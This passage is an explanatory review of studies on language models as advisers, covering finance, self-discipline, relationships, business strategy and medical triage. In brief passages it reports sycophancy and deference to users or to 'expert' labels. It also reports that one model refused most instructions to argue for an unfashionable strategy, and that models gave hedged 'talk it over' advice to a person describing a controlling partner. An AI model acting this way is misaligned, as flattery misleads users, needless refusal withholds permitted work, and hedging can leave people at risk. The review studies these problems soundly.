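Some differences between GPT-5.2's advice and the life cycle model may reflect weaknesses in the theory. In response to respondents' messages, GPT-5.2 recommended that employed people in their thirties hold 80% of their savings in shares, compared with 99% under the life cycle model. The life cycle model treats future wages as a fairly safe asset, which justifies investing a young worker's savings in riskier assets. If wages tend to fall when the stock market does, this argument is weaker, and GPT-5.2's more cautious advice could be better. Fourteen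 of the popular books also warn against holding only shares.

### Differences between the people who ask

To see how much the wording of a request matters, the researchers reran the simulation using messages from one group of respondents at a time. The simulated people had the same luck with jobs and investments in every run, so any differences came from the messages and the model's responses to them. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2.

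| Messages compared | Wealth at age 60 | Total saved | Share of savings in risky assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low financial literacy, against high | −4.1% | +1.4% (not significant) | −2.4 points |
| No earlier use of AI for financial advice, against earlier use | −5.7% | −4.3% | −0.2 points (not significant) |
| Women, against men | −4.1% | −0.5% (not significant) | −3.5 points |

Women and people with low financial literacy ended up with less wealth because the model recommended fewer shares to them, while people new to AI advice ended up with less because it recommended saving less. At age 60, women had on average almost $60,000 less than men. Shares are riskier than bonds, however, so lower average wealth does not by itself mean the advice was worse.

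Men wrote more about stocks and investment strategies, and women more about debt and savings products. To separate the effect of the message from the effect of knowing the writer's gender, the researchers randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to the 83% of respondents' messages that did not mention gender. Women's messages led to a share of risky assets 0.92 points lower than men's, regardless of the label. The label "I am a woman" lowered the share by a further 0.54 points, regardless of who wrote the message. So about two-thirds of this gap came from what people asked and one-third from how the model responded to their stated gender.

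For individual stocks, cryptocurrency and similar assets, the whole gap came from the messages. The July version of *AI Financial Advice* reports that race labels made almost no difference to the recommendations.

There was no such experiment for financial literacy, so we can't divide that gap in the same way. The message was the model's only evidence of a person's literacy. Blumberg reports that less knowledgeable respondents' messages conveyed less about their finances and led to less personalised advice. Only 19% of those who got at most three of five quiz questions right included a number in their investment request, compared with 30% of those who got all five right.

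The researchers do not say whether the model's response to gender is a mistake. The model may be making a reasonable guess about how much risk women are willing to take, or repeating a stereotype from its training text. Human advisers also recommend fewer shares to women, so a model could have learned this from professional sources as easily as from popular ones. Recommending fewer shares to someone whose message sounds cautious could likewise be good tailoring or sycophancy. To tell which, we would need to know how much risk the person could afford to take.

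## Everyday and management advice without a written standard

Nobody has written the equivalent of a clinical guideline for ending a relationship, getting up on time or deciding whether a company should compete on price. People ask language models about all of these, so researchers need another way to judge the answers. They have used votes from online communities, ratings by people who give advice at work, and the fit between the advice and the case.

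Reddit, a site of discussion forums, lets users vote each comment up or down. The resulting scores are easy to collect and show what a forum's community endorses, so they measure conventional advice, but only for that forum. Voters rarely learn whether the advice worked, and people who dislike a forum's usual answers probably stop visiting it.

Ratings by professionals can come closer to an expert standard if the raters know the subject, but the style of a reply also affects their ratings.

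Testing whether advice fits the case requires agreement only that two cases need different answers, not an agreed answer to every question. Suppose a tester writes pairs of cases that differ in one decisive fact, such as two similar companies, one of which will run out of cash in six weeks. An adviser who tells every company to invest for the long term will be right about one company in each pair, which scores 50% if each case counts separately but zero if both answers in a pair must be right. Scoring by pairs therefore reveals generic advice that an ordinary accuracy score would miss. Someone qualified still has to decide which facts are decisive.

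### Advice on self-discipline

In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared language models' advice with some of the best advice on r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum with over two million members. They drew 50 posts at random from 300 popular requests for help, after removing crises and other sensitive cases. For each post, they took the top-voted reply and another with more votes than about 90% of the replies. GPT-4o and GPT-5, then the newest model, each wrote a reply to the same post.

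The raters were 161 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They said they worked as teachers, therapists, personal trainers, career coaches or human resources staff, or in similar jobs. Each read two posts with four unlabelled replies, scored every reply on six statements, and then ranked the four.

On average, the raters thought both models' replies were clearer, more supportive, better tailored to the person and more likely to be effective than either human reply. The models also ranked clearly above the Reddit comments overall. Their lead grew when raters had to imagine the person following the advice for several months.

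GPT-4o scored slightly better than GPT-5 on nearly every statement, though raters found GPT-4o a little more eager to please. Kumar and colleagues conclude that better scores on general benchmarks do not automatically make a model a better adviser. It is reasonable to conclude that GPT-5 was no better here, but the evidence that it was worse is weak. The two models ranked about level overall, GPT-4o's lead on long-term benefit was not statistically significant, and the study made many comparisons without adjusting for their number.

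Kumar and colleagues call their raters experts but add that the raters "may not technically be" experts. A recruiter has practice advising people but may know nothing about the research on self-discipline. Experienced people can also share mistaken beliefs, such as the belief in learning styles that the surveys found among teachers.

A second experiment suggests that presentation accounts for part of the models' lead. For 25 of the posts, a language model wrote two edited versions of both the top Reddit reply and GPT-4o's reply. In one version it filled gaps that it found itself, and in the other it made only the changes that the earlier raters had asked for. A new group of 49 raters then ranked the four edited replies.

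The editing model was instructed to keep the original message, yet the two versions of the Reddit reply came first and last in the overall ranking. The top-ranked version averaged 317 words, compared with 113 for the original comments. The bottom-ranked one, which followed the raters' own suggestions, averaged 120. Raters may like longer and more orderly replies, as users of Search Arena did, but filling gaps can also improve advice, so length is not a complete explanation. On long-term benefit, both versions of GPT-4o's reply ranked above both versions of the human one.

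Raters in the first experiment preferred the models' replies even though hiding the labels did not fully hide the source. They identified the models' replies as AI-written far more often than the human replies, although they also suspected about one in five human replies of being AI-written.

Nobody in the study followed the advice, so the study cannot check a rater's prediction that a reply "is likely to be effective." Advice on self-discipline would suit a proper trial, because researchers could give people different replies at random and count the hours they studied or the mornings they got up on time.

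Kumar and colleagues also did not compare the advice in the replies. If GPT-4o's reply and the top comment both suggest leaving the phone in another room, GPT-4o's advice is conventional, even if it is better written. The ratings therefore do not show whether the models gave conventional advice.

### When to leave a relationship

*Recognition Without Authorization* (Van Nuenen, 2026), a much larger comparison, did look at the recommendations, though with a crude measure. It paired 11,565 posts from r/relationship_advice, written between October 2025 and January 2026, with the highest-voted substantial comment on each. Four small, cheap models (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, GPT-4.1-nano, Ministral 8B and a version of DeepSeek V3) received only the text of each post, with no instructions.

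The main measure is the *leave ratio*. A program counts terms for leaving, such as "leave", "divorce" and "walk away", and terms for staying, such as "stay", "forgive" and "couples therapy". The ratio is the number of leaving terms divided by the total for both groups. Another program compares phrases that give permission to act, such as "you can leave", with phrases that validate feelings, such as "that sounds really hard".

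The table shows results for all posts and for 153 posts on which at least 70% of qualifying comments used the language of leaving. The forum considered most of these 153 to be clear cases, such as abuse, threats to safety or discovered infidelity.

| Who replied | Leave ratio, all posts | Leave ratio, 153 clearest posts | Action to validation, all posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top commenters | 0.58 | 0.87 | 5 to 1 |
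| DeepSeek | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.4 to 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.3 to 1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.2 to 1 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.2 to 1 |

On the clearest posts, the models averaged 0.46, about half the commenters' figure. In one post, a woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone, criticised her friendships and timed her grocery trips. The top comment called this controlling and told her to start planning to leave. GPT-4.1-nano called her frustration understandable and suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling.

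Counting words misses a lot. For example, "Don't leave him" adds to the leave count. But two people compared 50 pairs of human and model replies. In 20 pairs, both saw a clear difference in how strongly the replies favoured leaving, and they agreed on its direction every time. The leave ratio is probably good enough for a difference this large.

The action-to-validation ratios, 5 to 1 for people and about 1 to 4 for models, are easier to misread. They differ mainly because the models used sympathetic phrases over 100 times as often as the commenters. A model could give someone as much permission to leave as a commenter did and still score low because it also expressed more sympathy.

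The effect of sympathy on a reply's score also depends on the standard used. Kumar and colleagues asked their raters whether a reply was supportive and respectful, so warmth raised its score. If the standard is instead a forum whose members vote for bluntness, the same warmth looks like a failure to give a straight answer.

These results are evidence against the idea that a model simply repeats popular advice. The models' training text probably includes years of similar Reddit comments, yet none of the models came close to the forum's usual advice. However, the forum doesn't represent the public well. Van Nuenen notes that its voting rewards certainty and that its advice is probably more extreme than what people hear from friends or family. "Talk to your partner" is also conventional advice, and a survey of ordinary people might find that they give it about as often as the models do.

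Van Nuenen suspects that safety training taught the models to avoid telling people what to do, and argues that this explanation fits the data better than simple averaging of the training text. The main reason is that the gap between commenters and models widens as the commenters agree more with each other. A model that could tell which cases are clear should hedge less on them, and so come closer to the commenters.

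But averaging can produce the same pattern. Suppose a model's leave ratio $m$ is a weighted average of the forum's ratio $h$ and the ratio $c$ in calmer writing about relationships, with weight $w$ on the forum. The gap is then

$$h-m=(1-w)(h-c).$$

If $c$ stays the same, the gap grows whenever $h$ does. With $w$ at 0.5 and $c$ at zero, the model's ratio would be 0.29 on all posts and 0.44 on the clearest ones, close to the four models' averages of 0.30 and 0.46. A widening gap therefore cannot rule out averaging, but the close match is not evidence for it either, because these values of $w$ and $c$ are convenient choices.

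Choosing the 153 posts by how often people recommended leaving also automatically raises the human figure. In clearer cases, the models' leave ratio rose by about half, as did the commenters', so the models' caution varied with the case.

The models' failure to recognise a problem explains only part of the gap. When van Nuenen had the models sort the posts by topic, all four put the same 891 posts in a category that involves harm. Their leave ratio on these posts was 0.39, compared with 0.64 for the commenters. On posts that no model put in such a category, the models' ratio was 0.28.

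A lack of ability doesn't fully explain the gap either. In a test on 500 posts, van Nuenen told the models to reply as a commenter on the forum would, which closed 38% of the gap in recommending exit. This fits the worked example of popular and professional documents, in which a clue about the source moves a model towards that source's answer. But the gap in giving permission grew by 77%, because the models became even more sympathetic. Larger models might behave differently on all of these measures.

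It is unclear whether the commenters or the models give better advice. The commenters have heard one side of the story and cannot check whether the person has money or somewhere to go. They also agree most on familiar kinds of story. Controlling behaviour is the topic of 28% of the clearest posts but only 8% of all posts, while cases with complicated responsibilities seldom produce a consensus. However, a model that suggests better communication to someone with an abusive partner may leave that person in danger.

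Professional guidance on partner abuse would be a better standard than either the votes or the models' habits. Van Nuenen used the forum only to measure differences, not as a standard of good advice, so the study does not establish whether the commenters or the models come closer to what specialists recommend. The leave ratio could not establish this anyway, because a reply that asks about immediate danger, gives a helpline number and explains how to prepare a safe departure might hardly use the word "leave". People who work with abuse victims would need to rate both sets of replies on these points without knowing who wrote them.

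### Same question, same answer

Different models can give the same answer even to questions that have no correct one. *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cody Collier asked 65 models from 30 companies everyday questions and collected 127,918 replies. Asked which book would change the user's life, the models named Viktor Frankl's *Man's Search for Meaning* 73% of the time. Asked what to study, they chose computer science in 90% of answers. When Collier told them to avoid the obvious choice, they mostly converged on the same second choice.

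It seems unlikely that 73% of people would name the same book. A model that matched the frequencies in its training text would probably give more varied answers, so something seems to be sharpening the distribution, perhaps typicality bias in post-training or a product's settings.

Still, when a question includes nothing about the person, giving everyone the same answer may be the best a model can do. Of the answers that named somewhere to put $10,000, 98% named an index fund, which economists also tend to recommend. Neely reports that specific details about the user's situation changed the answers. One person ran the experiment, but someone else recounted the data and found the same pattern.

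Other details, such as whether a policy is already in place, should change advice only a little. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (October 2026) reported on a study of 11 models that used nearly 55,000 prompts about choices such as which car to buy and whether to adopt a climate policy. The models said "yes" to a policy 70% of the time when it was already in place and 34% of the time when it was new. According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), the two versions described the same trade-off, but advice on recipes and home heating showed no clear bias.

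Some preference for an existing policy is sensible, because changing it costs money and people have made plans around it. These reasons probably do not justify doubling the approval rate. The university describes the models as favouring what is common or popular, but an existing policy may be neither. A town with an unusual parking scheme would still get advice to keep it. Such advice defers to what the user already does, which can look like sycophancy but differs from repeating what most people say.

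### Seven choices in business strategy

The best-known test of management advice asked whether models adapt their recommendations to the company. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, had models choose between two options in seven common dilemmas. University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting* lists them:

- exploring new opportunities or exploiting existing strengths
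- centralising or decentralising
- planning for the short or the long term
- competing or collaborating
- making radical or incremental changes
- differentiation (offering something distinctive) or commoditisation (selling a standard product on price)
- automating work or augmenting workers, which means using technology to help them do it.

Researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, in about 15,000 simulations, according to *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026). They varied the type of company, such as a start-up or a conglomerate, and the form of the question.

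The models mostly recommended differentiation, augmentation and a long-term focus, whatever the company. The exception was the choice between exploring and exploiting, where ChatGPT tended to recommend exploring and other models tended to recommend exploiting. Rewording the question or asking for pros and cons often made little difference, and describing the company in detail reduced these tendencies only modestly. Romasanta and colleagues call this "trendslop", advice that follows management fashion instead of the needs of the business.

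The 15,000 simulations make the result look more general than it is, because they cover only seven dilemmas. Another seven might produce different results. Spread evenly, the simulations would give about 300 answers per model for each dilemma, which is plenty to establish what a model prefers in each one.

The order of the options can also affect which one a model picks in a forced choice. Columbia Business School reports research in which models overwhelmingly favoured whichever option came first. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) found that models chose the first option when all the options were good, but later ones when they were worse. A test that always listed differentiation first could therefore appear to show a preference for it in a model that had none, so testers need to use both orders.

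The names of the options matter too. "Commoditisation" sounds like something that happens to a failing company, but the same option sounds like a plan when it is called "being the cheapest supplier". The University of Duisburg-Essen summary attributes the models' preferences partly to such connotations in business writing. A tester could check this by describing each option in neutral words. If a model then stopped preferring differentiation, its earlier preference would have come from the wording rather than the strategy.

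Managers rarely force a model to choose between two options, and without that constraint the models often recommended both, such as being distinctive and cheap at once. Strategy scholars consider such mixtures risky because they leave a company without clear priorities. Forced choices may still be relevant to ordinary advice, since Pradhan and colleagues found that the position a model takes when it has to choose can influence its later responses to a user.

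*Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order* reports a small replication on four of the dilemmas, with 240 runs of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 using three kinds of prompt. GPT-4o leaned towards the fashionable options when the prompt was generic. When the prompt described a specific organisation, GPT-4o reversed its recommendation and expressed more confidence in it. Claude was about equally sensitive to context.

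The 240 runs include only about ten for each combination of model, dilemma and prompt, so they are weak evidence against a study of 15,000. But both results may be right. Calling a company a "start-up" does not tell an adviser whether its customers care most about price, so it gives no reason to change the recommendation. A fuller description might give one. To find out whether models ignore context, we need to know whether the context should have changed the answer, and the paired cases described earlier would provide that information.

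The replication also told the models outright to argue for the less fashionable option. Claude failed to comply in 75% of these runs (about 30 of 40) and GPT-4o in 27.5% (about 11 of 40). Claude was most reluctant to argue for aggressive competition over collaboration. The paper attributes this to values that Claude acquired in reinforcement learning, but did not test this explanation. The newer models that Pradhan and colleagues tested did not have this difficulty, so the reluctance may be specific to that model or to those prompts.

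### Is fashionable advice wrong?

Rogelberg quotes the researchers' comparison of a language model to a junior consultant, "parroting what's popular rather than what's right for a particular situation". The experiment supports the claim that models give much the same recommendation to different companies, but to show that the recommendation is wrong, we would also need to know what works.

Suppose, for illustration, that differentiation is the better choice for 70% of companies. An adviser who always recommends it will be right 70% of the time. An adviser who studies each company closely but judges only 65% of them correctly will do worse. Tailoring the advice helps only if the adviser can identify the exceptions accurately enough. The experiment didn't measure how common the exceptions are or how well anyone can identify them.

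The critics have a theoretical argument. Michael Porter, one of the best-known writers on strategy, treats low cost as a well-established way to compete, so a model that almost never recommends it must be wrong about some companies. Favoring the long term is also poor advice for a company that is about to run out of money. A fixed preference therefore causes errors, but we don't know how many, or whether a human consultant would make fewer.

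The options the models favour may reflect expert opinion as well as popular opinion. Business schools and consultants helped to spread them, so a model that recommends augmentation may be following conventional professional advice, much as GPT-5.2 did with the 4% rule for retirement. Finding out would require giving the same seven dilemmas and company descriptions to managers and strategy scholars. If most of the scholars also chose differentiation every time, the models would be meeting the expert standard, to the extent that one exists.

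The cause is equally uncertain. *Mean Articulation Machines* argues that models' successes and failures in strategy both come from their sensitivity to the frequencies in their training text. The argument is conceptual, and models could also have learned to prefer pleasant-sounding options from human raters, who may like reading about helping workers more than about replacing them.

Business-school cases could supply some of the missing references. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) uses them to test models on open-ended tasks such as advising a hospital's chief medical officer. Because publishers license the cases, they are less likely to be in the models' training data. Each case also gives enough detail to judge whether advice fits it. But a score on such a task reflects what teachers think a good analysis contains, and the company in the case may have succeeded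 or failed for other reasons.

Researchers disagree about how well models do strategy overall. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026) is fairly favourable, citing early signs that models can generate and assess strategic proposals, though it acknowledges that they reason poorly about causes. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) cites benchmarks in which leading models wrote coherent strategies but struggled to adapt, respond to competitors and find a distinctive position.

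Models' weakness at finding a distinctive position matters because strategic advice, unlike most advice, can lose value when everyone follows it. Bakeries in a town can't stand out by all following the same plan, whereas introducing peanut early works as well for each baby however many parents do it. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) had already warned that models might reproduce widely accepted strategies and so make companies' ideas less distinctive, and Neely makes a similar point about competitors who consult the same few models.

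How much this matters depends on the level of detail at which the models agree. Two bakeries could both follow the advice to "differentiate", one by selling rye bread and the other by selling wedding cakes. The seven dilemmas only measure agreement on the general direction. A more useful experiment would have the models write complete plans for several competitors in the same market, and count how many plans offered the same product to the same customers.

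## Using language models as advisers

Most studies of AI advice score the model's text. But the user also has to describe the problem, understand the reply and decide what to do, so a model that meets the expert standard in a test may still not help its users much.

### A trial with members of the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this in an Oxford-led trial with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action for each, using a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions a patient should consider. Participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them, chose a course of action, and named the conditions behind their choice.

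The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups consulted one model each, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searched the web before answering. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Most chose a search engine or a website they trusted, most often the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each group supplied 600 responses between August and October 2024.

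| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Participants using any of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Participants with a model were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and they were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the model users' responses named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group's would.

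The gap between 95% and 34% is partly due to the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so a model that lists many conditions has more chances to be correct than a participant, who named 1.33 on average. The gap is smaller for the choice of action, which is a fairer comparison because models and participants each had to pick one option. The models alone averaged 56.3% correct and participants about 43%, and the difference between Llama 3 and its users was not statistically significant.

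On average, trial participants who used a model chose no worse a course of action than those who used other sources. But some individual replies were badly wrong, and Rebecca Payne, the trial's lead medical practitioner, warns in Bangor University's announcement that asking a model about symptoms can be dangerous.

### Where the information was lost

Working alone, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. When participants talked to them, a relevant condition came up in 66 to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. Fewer than 35% of participants' final answers included one, so the larger drop was between the conversation and the final answer.

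The earlier loss arose partly because participants left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 of them, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model.

The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave the Australian emergency number to someone in Britain.

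Participants then had to decide which suggestions to believe. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' lists. Of the conditions participants finally named, 38.7% were on the lists, so participants were hardly better at picking out the good suggestions than someone choosing at random.

Ordinary tests would have missed most of these problems. Models sometimes scored over 80% on exam questions about conditions for which their users scored below 20% in the trial. The researchers also repeated the trial with GPT-4o playing the participants. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their scores on each scenario did not predict those of real people. Their answers also varied far too little, since in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right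 action or all ten chose a wrong one.

All three models date from 2024, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT four days after the trial appeared. Newer models may ask better questions and recommend a single option more clearly, but Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether better test scores will lead to better results for real users. In the study by Wu and colleagues, physicians left out good suggestions from GPT-5.4, so at least the second loss seems not to be limited to older models or to people without medical training.

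### Answers labelled as coming from experts

A model can also receive wrong information. A user may tell a chatbot what "my doctor says", or a search tool may retrieve a page that claims expert backing. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) tested how much attributing a claim to an expert matters by itself.

Researchers gave four models (Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1) 900 yes-or-no questions on reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgement. Each prompt included a claim that one to nine friends, experts or other language models had given the same answer. The researchers had made these answers up, and they were right half the time regardless of who had supposedly given them. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when nine others supposedly agreed on it, next to their usual error rates.

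| Task | Nine experts were wrong | Nine language models were wrong | Usual error rate, by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% | 10–12% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% | 4–11% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% | 13–38% |

Friends had about the same influence as other language models. In a second experiment, one expert and one language model disagreed. The models being tested changed their original answer only about 7% of the time on the first two tasks and 13% on moral questions, but 81 to 95% of those changes were towards the expert's answer.

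This deference is not necessarily a mistake. Take a model that is right 88% of the time on yes-or-no questions and an expert who is right 95% of the time. If they make mistakes independently and disagree, the expert is right with probability

$$\frac{0.95\times0.12}{0.95\times0.12+0.05\times0.88}\approx 0.72.$$

A model in this position should follow the expert. The models in the experiment had no information showing that the "experts" were right only half the time.

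The weakness is that anyone can write the word "experts" in a prompt. Bajaj and Tiganj used one-line claims and forced choices, so their results don't directly show how a model would treat a longer document that gives reasons. Models may also defer to such documents, which would fit two other results. One-sided documents raised acceptance of myths in most models in the myth tests, and superseded guidance made every model worse in the BMJ Best Practice tests. A product that retrieves documents has to check where they come from and when they were published, because an old guideline looks as authoritative as its replacement and a model may not check these things reliably.

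### When very many people share one adviser

A language model with a systematic error could mislead everyone who asks it the same question, while a bad doctor misleads only the patients of one practice. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic's models should behave. They point out that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing so, and they want it to avoid a "homogenization of views".

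Researchers have so far measured the similarity of models' answers, as in the comparison with the economists' votes and Collier's experiment with everyday questions. These studies did not follow anyone who took the advice, so the consequences described below are arguments that use invented numbers.

Suppose that $n$ people each have a probability $p$ of getting wrong advice, and that $\rho$ is the correlation between any two people's errors. The share of people who get wrong advice averages $p$ in every case, but its variance is

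$$p(1-p)\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

With a million people and $p$ at 10%, if advisers are independent ($\rho=0$), the share of people who get wrong advice has a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points, so almost exactly 100,000 are misled. If everyone gets the same answer from one model ($\rho=1$), there is a 90% chance that nobody is misled and a 10% chance that all million are, and adding more people does not change these odds.

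One model and a million equally reliable separate advisers would mislead the same expected number of people, but a million errors at once are probably worse than a steady supply of smaller ones. People often discover bad advice because a friend or a second doctor disagrees, and that stops working if everyone has asked the same model. However, the developer can correct a shared error for everyone at once, which nobody can do for a million separate advisers.

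Less variety can also slow learning. If Israeli and British parents had all followed one adviser that recommended delaying peanut, the difference in allergy rates that helped prompt the LEAP trial would not have existed. But official guidelines deliberately reduce variety too. A shared adviser does the most harm where the evidence is weak and people's different choices are still informative.

Whether revised guidance spreads more slowly depends on how the model receives it. If writing on a subject grows by 10% a year, the simple calculation of how new advice builds up in training text puts its share at 39% after five years and 55% after eight. A model that matched these frequencies and always gave its most likely answer would still give everyone the old advice in year five, but would give everyone the new advice in year eight. If people post the model's old advice online, the added text could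 delay the switch further.

The real models that Guan and colleagues tested did better than this, choosing current recommendations much more often than outdated ones. A developer can also add a new guideline to the prompt on the day it appears, whereas advice on peanuts took years to reach many parents. A model that many people consult could therefore greatly speed up or slow down the spread of guidance, depending on how well its developer maintains it.

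### What people would otherwise consult

It makes more sense to compare a model with the advice people would otherwise use than with a perfect adviser that nobody has. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, which used ten scenarios and British adults, the control group relied on older methods and did slightly better than the people who used models. But the control group had unusually good alternatives, since the NHS offers free advice written for the public. The result might be different where people depend on forums or advertising.

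*Unveiling the Potential of Large Language Models in Transforming Chronic Disease Management*, a systematic review, reports that models' answers were easier to understand than web pages. It also found missing and contradictory answers, even in a tool that used retrieval. Readable advice helps only if it is correct, and people in the trial had trouble deciding which of several readable suggestions to trust.

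In other fields, the alternative to a model's advice is often worse. The models that Richter and colleagues tested accepted fewer myths about the brain than teachers usually do, and many respondents in *AI Financial Advice* might have managed their savings better by following even conventional advice.

Millions of people already share advisers when they see the same top search results or read the same NHS page. Switching from search engines to language models therefore replaces some shared errors with others, and the correlation between people's errors may rise less than the comparison with a million independent advisers suggests. It should rise more for questions people used to ask friends and colleagues, whose advice varies much more.

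### What Anthropic and OpenAI say their models should do

The developers of the most widely used models have published how they intend the models to behave. Askell and colleagues want Claude's confidence to match the evidence and sound reasoning, even when this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. They also want it to disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and to admit when it is uncertain. They consider it dishonest to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy.

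OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a different emphasis. For factual questions, the assistant should provide evidence-based information from reliable sources and give most weight to the positions with the strongest scientific support. Where there are several perspectives, it should give them attention in proportion to their "level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidence usually agree, but in 2000 the advice to delay introducing peanut was widely accepted and had little evidence behind it. The quoted wording doesn't specify which should count for more in such a case.

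On medical, legal and financial questions, OpenAI's default is to inform people without giving definitive advice that should come from a licensed professional. In one of its examples, a user asks whether to buy a company's stock. In the recommended reply, the assistant declines to give direct advice on that stock but mentions that index funds serve most people better, a general recommendation common to popular books and economists.

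OpenAI has similar rules for relationship advice. If a user asks "Should I break up with him?", the assistant should help the user think rather than just answer "yes". This resembles the reluctance van Nuenen found in the relationship study. OpenAI added the section containing this example in October 2025, after releasing GPT-4.1-nano, so the section itself cannot explain that model's caution.

The October 2025 text is no longer the latest. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The first change applies to leading questions, such as the teacher's request for material for "visual learners".

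Neither document is evidence of how models behave. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a "north star for intended behavior". *SpecEval* (2025) addresses how to measure whether models conform to such specifications. The expert-label experiment does not show whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's models conform, since none of the four models it tested came from either company.

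### Deferring to experts or following the evidence

The best argument for deferring to expert bodies is that departing from them requires a rare skill. Suppose 950 of 1,000 official recommendations are right and 50 are wrong. A model that spots 60% of the wrong ones and rejects 5% of the right ones will fix 30 recommendations and spoil about 48. To fix more than it spoils, it would have to reject fewer than about 3% of the right ones. This assumes that all mistakes are equally serious and that the model always finds the right replacement, which favors the model.

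Expert bodies also publish their reasons, so outsiders can check and challenge them. A model that overrules a guideline does so in private conversations, where a mistake is harder to notice. If it makes the same mistake with everyone, the harm could be large.

One argument for following the evidence is that expert bodies are sometimes wrong for years, as American paediatricians were about peanuts. Official bodies also disagree, as the European and American ones did about peanuts, so "follow the official advice" does not always give a single answer. Guidelines also describe typical patients, so following one can be wrong for an 87-year-old on several drugs.

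Separating the recommendation from the strength of the evidence resolves much of the disagreement. Before the LEAP trial, a model could have reported the official advice on peanut and said that little evidence supported it. This seems a sensible default for high-stakes questions, with outright disagreement reserved for cases where strong evidence has appeared since the guideline was issued. But a parent still has to decide whether to feed the baby peanut, and if they ask for one answer, the model will have to give either the official one or its own.

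### Checks for someone deploying an adviser

The tests of health advice give good reason for *testing on discriminating and recently revised questions*. When GPT-5 chose a wrong answer about a changed guideline, it usually chose the superseded one, which an overall accuracy score would hide. Testers should put some questions in the words of users who already believe the wrong answer. They should also ask each question several times, since *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* cites reports of answers that conflict with guidelines and of answers that vary between attempts. They should watch real people use the product too, because simulated users were a poor substitute in the Oxford-led trial. There is good evidence that such tests find faults, but there isn't yet good evidence that products which pass them lead to better decisions.

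*Supplying dated guidance* has the most direct support. In the BMJ Best Practice tests, current guidance in the prompt helped more than web search did, while superseded guidance did harm. The deployer should remove old editions, show the date to the user and supply only the relevant section. ChronoEvo found that models can still leave out conditions and doses from guidance in the prompt, so someone has to check the answers for omissions. In November 2026, OpenAI began to offer developers healthcare versions of its models that can search an index of medical evidence and cite what they find, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

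The evidence for *asking for missing facts* is indirect. Participants in the trial often left out symptoms, which doctors try to learn by interviewing patients. The professional-style finance prompt supplied every account balance and brought GPT-5.2's advice closer to economic theory, but it also changed many other things. A direct test would randomly assign people to a model that answers at once or one that asks a few questions first, then compare their decisions. Long questionnaires might drive people away, so the model should ask only for facts that could change the recommendation.

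*Showing expert disagreement* is mainly a matter of honesty, and there is little evidence about how it affects decisions. It could make them worse, since people in the trial struggled to choose among two or three suggestions. An adviser should probably mention disagreement only where qualified people are divided, and still suggest what to do in the meantime. Presenting two equal sides would misinform the user on a question like the one about carbon taxes, where nearly all the economists agreed.

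*Retesting after each model change* matters because the product can change without the deployer doing anything. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models. A model can also change while keeping its name. In January 2026, OpenAI unintentionally reduced how long GPT-5.2 spent thinking at one setting, and did not restore it until 4 February. OpenAI's notes on these changes show that models change often, but not how much their advice changes. Developers who use OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API) have more control, since several of the models retired from ChatGPT remained available there. They should still repeat the tests whenever they change the model, the instructions or the document collection, and whenever experts revise a guideline the adviser relies on.
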